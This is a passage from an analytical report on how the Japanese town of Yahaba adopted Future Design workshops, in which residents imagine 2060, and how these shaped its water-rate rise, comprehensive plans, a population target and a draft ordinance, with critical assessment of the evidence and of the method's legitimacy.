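The groups' pictures of the future changed considerably. As people of today, group B expected a more efficient version of the existing service. As people of 2050, it described a supply that mainly supplemented the water households obtained for themselves, for instance from groundwater. Group C imagined that a great earthquake had struck in 2035, and urged the city to decide how to deal with its deteriorating pipes. The proposals changed less. Group B wanted better public consultation from both standpoints,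 and cooperation with neighbouring cities also came up in both.

The Suita study improved on Yahaba's because participants filled in questionnaires before the workshops and at four points during them, so the researchers could see what had changed before anyone took the future role. But it again had a fixed order and no comparison group. Some ratings also reversed between the last two questionnaires, although the participants were speaking for 2050 both times.

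After taking the future role, officials judging water policy gave less importance to a safe and stable supply, and more to cost-effectiveness and better services for citizens. Hara and colleagues suggest that this was because the officials expected households to manage much of their own water by 2050. The officials may be right, but if they are wrong, people in 2050 will depend on the mains as much as people do now, and the officials who spoke for them will have given too little weight to the safe and stable supply they need most.

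## How the town adopted the method, 2015 to 2026

The first policy that Yahaba's officials credit to Future Design is the management strategy for the town's water supply. Yahaba finished it in fiscal 2015, though waterworks had until fiscal 2020 to draw one up. The strategy called for replacing pipes on a 70-year cycle and raising water rates to pay for the work.

### The water strategy and the rate rise

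The 2015–16 workshops had produced pictures of the whole town in 2060. The water supporters then took the role of 2060 residents and asked what kind of water service such a town would need. According to Ichioka's case study, one supporter proposed raising water rates during these sessions, and all the others agreed.

Yoshioka's 2019 slides outline the reasoning. Iwate Medical University was moving to Yahaba, which would make the town a centre for disaster medicine. Its future residents should therefore be able to stay at home after a disaster, and the town might also have to take in evacuees, so the water supply had to be able to withstand disasters. The supporters also talked about roads, because digging up pipes damages the road surface. Yoshioka writes in his article for the Japan Economic Foundation that nobody had raised road maintenance in earlier workshops, and he attributes the idea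 to taking the standpoint of 2060.

The administration, the assembly and residents agreed on the rate rise in 2018, and Ichioka describes the agreement as amicable. Neither Ichioka nor Yoshioka gives the size of the increase, so it is impossible to judge how much residents gave up or whether the money covers a 70-year cycle.

The residents' willingness to pay more did not come from Future Design, because the supporters had already offered to do so in 2012, before Yoshioka heard of the method. In fiscal 2014 they backed a price rise to replace pipes every 80 years. The clearest change in fiscal 2015 was that the cycle was shortened to 70 years, which means laying about 14% more pipe each year.

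Even that change may have had other causes. The supporters had been studying the subject for about seven years, and no comparison group worked on the strategy as present-day residents. The hospital's move was already known in 2015, so anyone could have taken it into account. Earlier water workshops had already led the town to schedule work sooner on the pipes serving hospitals and evacuation centres. The method probably widened the discussion and may have made the plan more ambitious, but the town was already heading for a rate rise.

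### From the waterworks to the whole town hall

Officials kept the mayor, Shozo Takahashi, informed of the water workshops' results. In fiscal 2016 they used the method for the plan covering public housing and other facilities. The mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in a 2018 policy speech (Saijo, 2024, *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma*). In April 2019 the town set up a Future Strategy Office within its planning and finance division and wrote Future Design into the office's duties.

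The town next decided to extend the method to all its policies by using it for its comprehensive plan, the highest-level plan it has. Yoshioka relied mainly on interviews in which people who had spoken for 2060 described the role. This was slight evidence, since there were only a handful of interviews. He also trusted his instinct as an official and a student of public administration.

The method has since become routine. Officials and assembly members received training in it in 2021, new employees learn about it when they join, and staff who facilitate workshops have a preparatory session. Yoshioka's timeline shows 28 workshops by 2022. Yahaba also applied to join "Super City", a national scheme for towns built around shared data. It told a government hearing in May 2021 that its proposal was based on the future its residents had drawn up through Future Design. The proposal included online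 medical appointments, monitoring for old people who fall, and warnings to individuals about their risk of illness.

In 2023 the town upgraded the Future Strategy Office to a division. The town's current comprehensive plan uses the number of projects with Future Design workshops as a performance indicator, and the town planned two such projects for fiscal 2025. The indicator encourages other divisions to try the method, but it measures only how often they use the method, not whether the workshops change policy.

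### Asking the same residents twice

Until fiscal 2010, national law required every municipality to have a comprehensive plan. Yahaba still makes one by choice. A basic concept sets the town's goals for eight years, and two successive four-year basic plans set out the measures. In 2019 the town had to write the basic plan for fiscal 2020 to 2023.

Preparations began with a postal survey, which Masaaki Takahashi, the official in charge, describes in *フューチャー・デザインを活用した総合計画策定* (2020). Between December 2018 and February 2019, the town wrote to 2,000 randomly chosen residents aged 18 to 79, and 728 (36.4%) replied. Respondents first answered as themselves, then later in the questionnaire answered some of the questions again, this time representing the interests of Yahaba's residents in 2060. Takahashi gives the results for land use, where respondents could choose two priorities.

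| Priority for land use | As residents of today | On behalf of 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect nature and keep development to a minimum | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| Mainly preserve farmland | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| Develop housing land | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| Develop chosen areas for business and industry | 32.5% | 25.8% |
| No further development | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Other | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| No answer | 1.3% | 7.5% |

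Support for development fell, partly because more answers were blank. With blanks excluded, the two development options together fell from 47% of choices to 39%, so most of the drop remains. The sample was also far larger than the number of participants in any of the workshops.

But respondents saw both questions in the same questionnaire and in the same order, and some may have changed their answer because they thought the second question called for a different one. Land use is only one example from the survey, and answers to other questions may have changed less. The extra blanks could have come from people who were tired of a long form or did not feel able to speak for the people of 2060. The answers also do not show what would be good for later residents, who may need the jobs that development brings.

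### Twenty-five residents and 110 proposals

The town needed approval from its comprehensive development committee before it could use Future Design in the plan. The committee, known as the 60-member committee, consists of residents and representatives of local organisations. Officials showed members a video in which former participants described how the role had changed them, and then let members try the role briefly. The committee approved, and 11 of its members later joined the residents' workshops.

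The workshops met six times between 1 June and 17 August 2019. The town recruited openly through leaflets, its newsletter and appeals to the committee and the assembly. Twenty-five people in their 20s to 70s took part, 18 of them men, whereas most participants in the 2015–16 and 2017 workshops had been women. If the 11 committee members were among the 25, more than two-fifths of the people making proposals also sat on the committee that would examine the plan.

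Participants spent the first two sessions discussing the town's present needs and its past. Masaaki Takahashi told Ichioka that people come to such meetings with things they want to say, and would have no chance to say them if they were sent straight to the future. In the third session, participants imagined living in Yahaba around 2060. In the remaining three, they wrote advice from that time to the people of 2019. Junior officials from several divisions facilitated the sessions, with instructions to get residents talking to one another and not to steer them.

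Each group imagined a different 2060, and officials had no good reason to prefer one vision over another. They also recognised that each vision depended heavily on who was in the group. They therefore put the visions aside and used the groups' advice, because they thought it did not depend on any single picture of the future. That is only partly true, since a group that expects robots to do the farming will give different advice from one that expects empty fields. But a proposal that makes sense in several futures is a safer basis for policy than a detailed vision of one.

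The groups made 110 proposals, and the participants voted on them. Officials set aside 44 because they concerned individual projects and were too detailed for a basic plan. Of the other 66, they adopted 55 (83.3%) and rejected or postponed the rest because those were impractical or depended on outside events. An "FD" mark in the published plan shows which measures drew on the workshops.

The rate is high partly because the officials drafting the plan had agreed in advance to respect the proposals as far as possible for the sake of the future. The town did not compare the 55 proposals with what it would otherwise have written, so some of them might have been in the plan anyway. Hardy writes in the magazine article *What Happens When a Town Governs From the Future?* that citizens trained in Future Design now make over 80% of the town's policies. Hardy appears to have misread the adoption rate,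 which applies to 66 proposals for one plan.

### The hot springs and other results

The clearest reversal concerned Yahaba's hot springs. The previous plan had promised to revive them as a tourist attraction, but visitor numbers fell, the buildings aged and inns closed until only the town's own lodgings were left. Before work on the new plan began, some people thought the town might have to cut back the resort or close it, but the workshop participants argued that future residents would need the resort. The final plan promotes the springs, a park, a campsite, an avenue of pines and other sights in the west of the town as one district.

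The workshops brought about a real change of direction, but it is less clear that the change favours the people of 2060. They will enjoy the district if it recovers, but will inherit the cost of keeping it open if it does not. In 2015, another group speaking for the people of 2060 had advised the town to avoid public buildings that might fall out of use, so speaking as future residents can evidently lead people to either conclusion.

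Ichioka reports that local organisations have been working on the western district and that people inside and outside the town hall have tried to carry out other proposals, but does not say how many of the 55 proposals the town carried out. The town also created a "community supporters" scheme for workshop participants who wanted to stay involved, and residents now help with new projects more often. Masaaki Takahashi thinks proposals are hard to start without groundwork. When an opportunity comes up, he says, officials can point out that residents once asked for the idea, which helps get work started.

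### Thirty thousand people

For the next comprehensive plan, covering fiscal 2024 to 2031, the town held a shorter exercise. Participants in 2019 had found six sessions a burden and one of the reading assignments too difficult. In February and March 2023, 22 residents met twice, first as people of today and then, wearing happi coats, as people of the future. The new exercise had one session in the future role, down from four.

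The plan for 2016 to 2023 assumed that the population would grow from 27,134 to 30,000. Instead it was about 26,200 in April 2024, according to slides by the town's planning and finance division, *矢巾町フューチャー・デザイン条例案の検討について* (2024). The new plan again assumes 30,000, by 2031. The population would have to grow by about 15% in seven years to reach that, after falling by about 3% over the previous eight.

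The town may intend the figure as a goal rather than a forecast. But a figure that is too high affects services whose costs are mostly fixed, as Yoshioka showed for water. If a town sets charges assuming that 30,000 people will share a fixed cost and only 26,200 do, each has to pay about 15% more than planned.

The population target appears in the town's basic concept, but the town held both sets of workshops to inform the basic plans beneath it. One session in 2019 did review the basic concept, but the target stayed the same. Future Design therefore changed many of the town's measures without correcting a doubtful assumption about how many people they would serve.

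### The ordinance that did not reach the assembly

In January 2020 Masaaki Takahashi named guidelines and an ordinance as possible next steps. An official who moved from the tax division to the planning division later took up the idea of an ordinance, inspired by the Welsh law on the well-being of future generations. That law places duties on public bodies and provides for a commissioner to speak for future generations. Yahaba had neither, and the planning division argued in its slides that the town's system had no means of resisting a popular demand that harmed later residents.

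The division considered having a commissioner but decided against it, although the law would have allowed one. The post might carry so much power that it became a formality in practice. It would also overlap with the work of the town's auditors, and the commissioner would face a heavy workload and considerable mental strain. The town also doubted that it could find suitable people.

Masako Ichihara, a researcher at the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature in Kyoto, wrote the first version of the ordinance. Officials and other researchers then turned it from a statement of principles into a set of procedures. The 2024 draft had 25 articles, with these main provisions:

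- Residents would have to try to consider the happiness of future residents in their daily lives and cooperate with the town's policies for it.
- The town would have to make policy with future residents in mind, using Future Design and similar methods to reconcile their interests with those of people today.
- The mayor would have to draw up a comprehensive plan and consider future residents in doing so.
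- A Future Design council of up to ten people, appointed by the mayor, would examine policies and give the town its opinion.

The draft's nickname came from *yanbe ni*, local dialect for "just right". Its early definition of Future Design included reducing the present generation's benefits or greatly changing its way of life. The drafters wanted to revise this into a compromise between the present and future generations. That is easier to accept but requires less of people today than Saijo's idea of futurability.

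According to the slides, the ordinance would have let the town resist popular demands that harmed future residents. The council's powers hardly support this claim. It could advise the mayor, who would also choose its members, but the slides mention no power to delay or block a decision. The council would have been useful mainly for putting an objection on record before the assembly voted.

Officials took the draft ordinance to the mayor and were told that it might be too specific for an ordinance and that administrative guidelines might have been enough. The drafters also wondered whether it had made the comprehensive plan and Future Design look like the same thing. The draft did not go to the assembly in September 2024. The mayor still defended Future Design when an assembly member asked about it that month, and the officials hoped to try again at a better time.

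In March 2026 Ichioka said the town was still working on guidelines to make Future Design a permanent part of its administration. No ordinance had been reported by December 2026. Eight years after the declaration, the method still depends largely on the support of the mayor and his officials, and a later mayor could drop it without repealing anything.

### Can 25 volunteers speak for the unborn?

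Giving the method a permanent role would make its legitimacy more important. The 25 residents who advised the town in 2019 were volunteers. The people of 2060 had no say in choosing them, and the residents' groups disagreed about what 2060 would be like. The town also ran the workshops and supplied the facilitators. A practice guide on the internal affairs ministry's website warns facilitators not to lead participants towards particular opinions, a risk that is greater when the facilitators' employer has to write the resulting plan.

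Saijo writes that in recent practice participants imagine a future society, work out how it came about and advise the people of today, without being told to represent anyone. On this view the exercise is a way of thinking, and its results should be judged on their merits. That answers much of the objection, but Yahaba's survey asked people to represent the residents of 2060, and the town's plan marks some measures as coming from the future's point of view.

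Yoshioka defends the workshops on other grounds, drawing on the Japanese political scientists Masaru Nishio and Keiichi Matsushita. He argues that citizens, rather than officials alone, should work out what the public needs by discussing their conflicting interests, and that futurability brings later generations' interests into that discussion. The argument supports public deliberation, but it is stronger for a large and varied group than for two dozen volunteers, most of them men.

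The best answer to the objection is that the volunteers did not decide anything. Officials selected from their proposals, the 60-member committee examined the draft, the town invited public comments, and the plan then needed the approval of the 18-member assembly. The assembly also agreed to the rate rise. This settles who had the authority, but not how much influence the volunteers had. Officials had agreed to give their proposals special respect, and an assembly member may find it awkward to oppose a measure presented as being for future residents. And the more control elected bodies keep, the less the method can correct their tendency to favour living voters.

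Outside accounts of Yahaba have mostly been sympathetic, and independent criticism is hard to find. Masters and Ramakrishnan, in *The Promise of Future Design*, recommend the method to American local governments and repeat the idea that imaginary future generations could act as "a new constituent". They also call for rules that turn good intentions into decisions. But future residents, unlike ordinary constituents, cannot vote out a representative who serves them badly. For now, advice that elected bodies can reject is easier to justify than a formal vote on behalf of the people of 2060. The town could strengthen that advice by drawing participants at random, as it did in 2017, and by publishing its reasons for each proposal it rejects.
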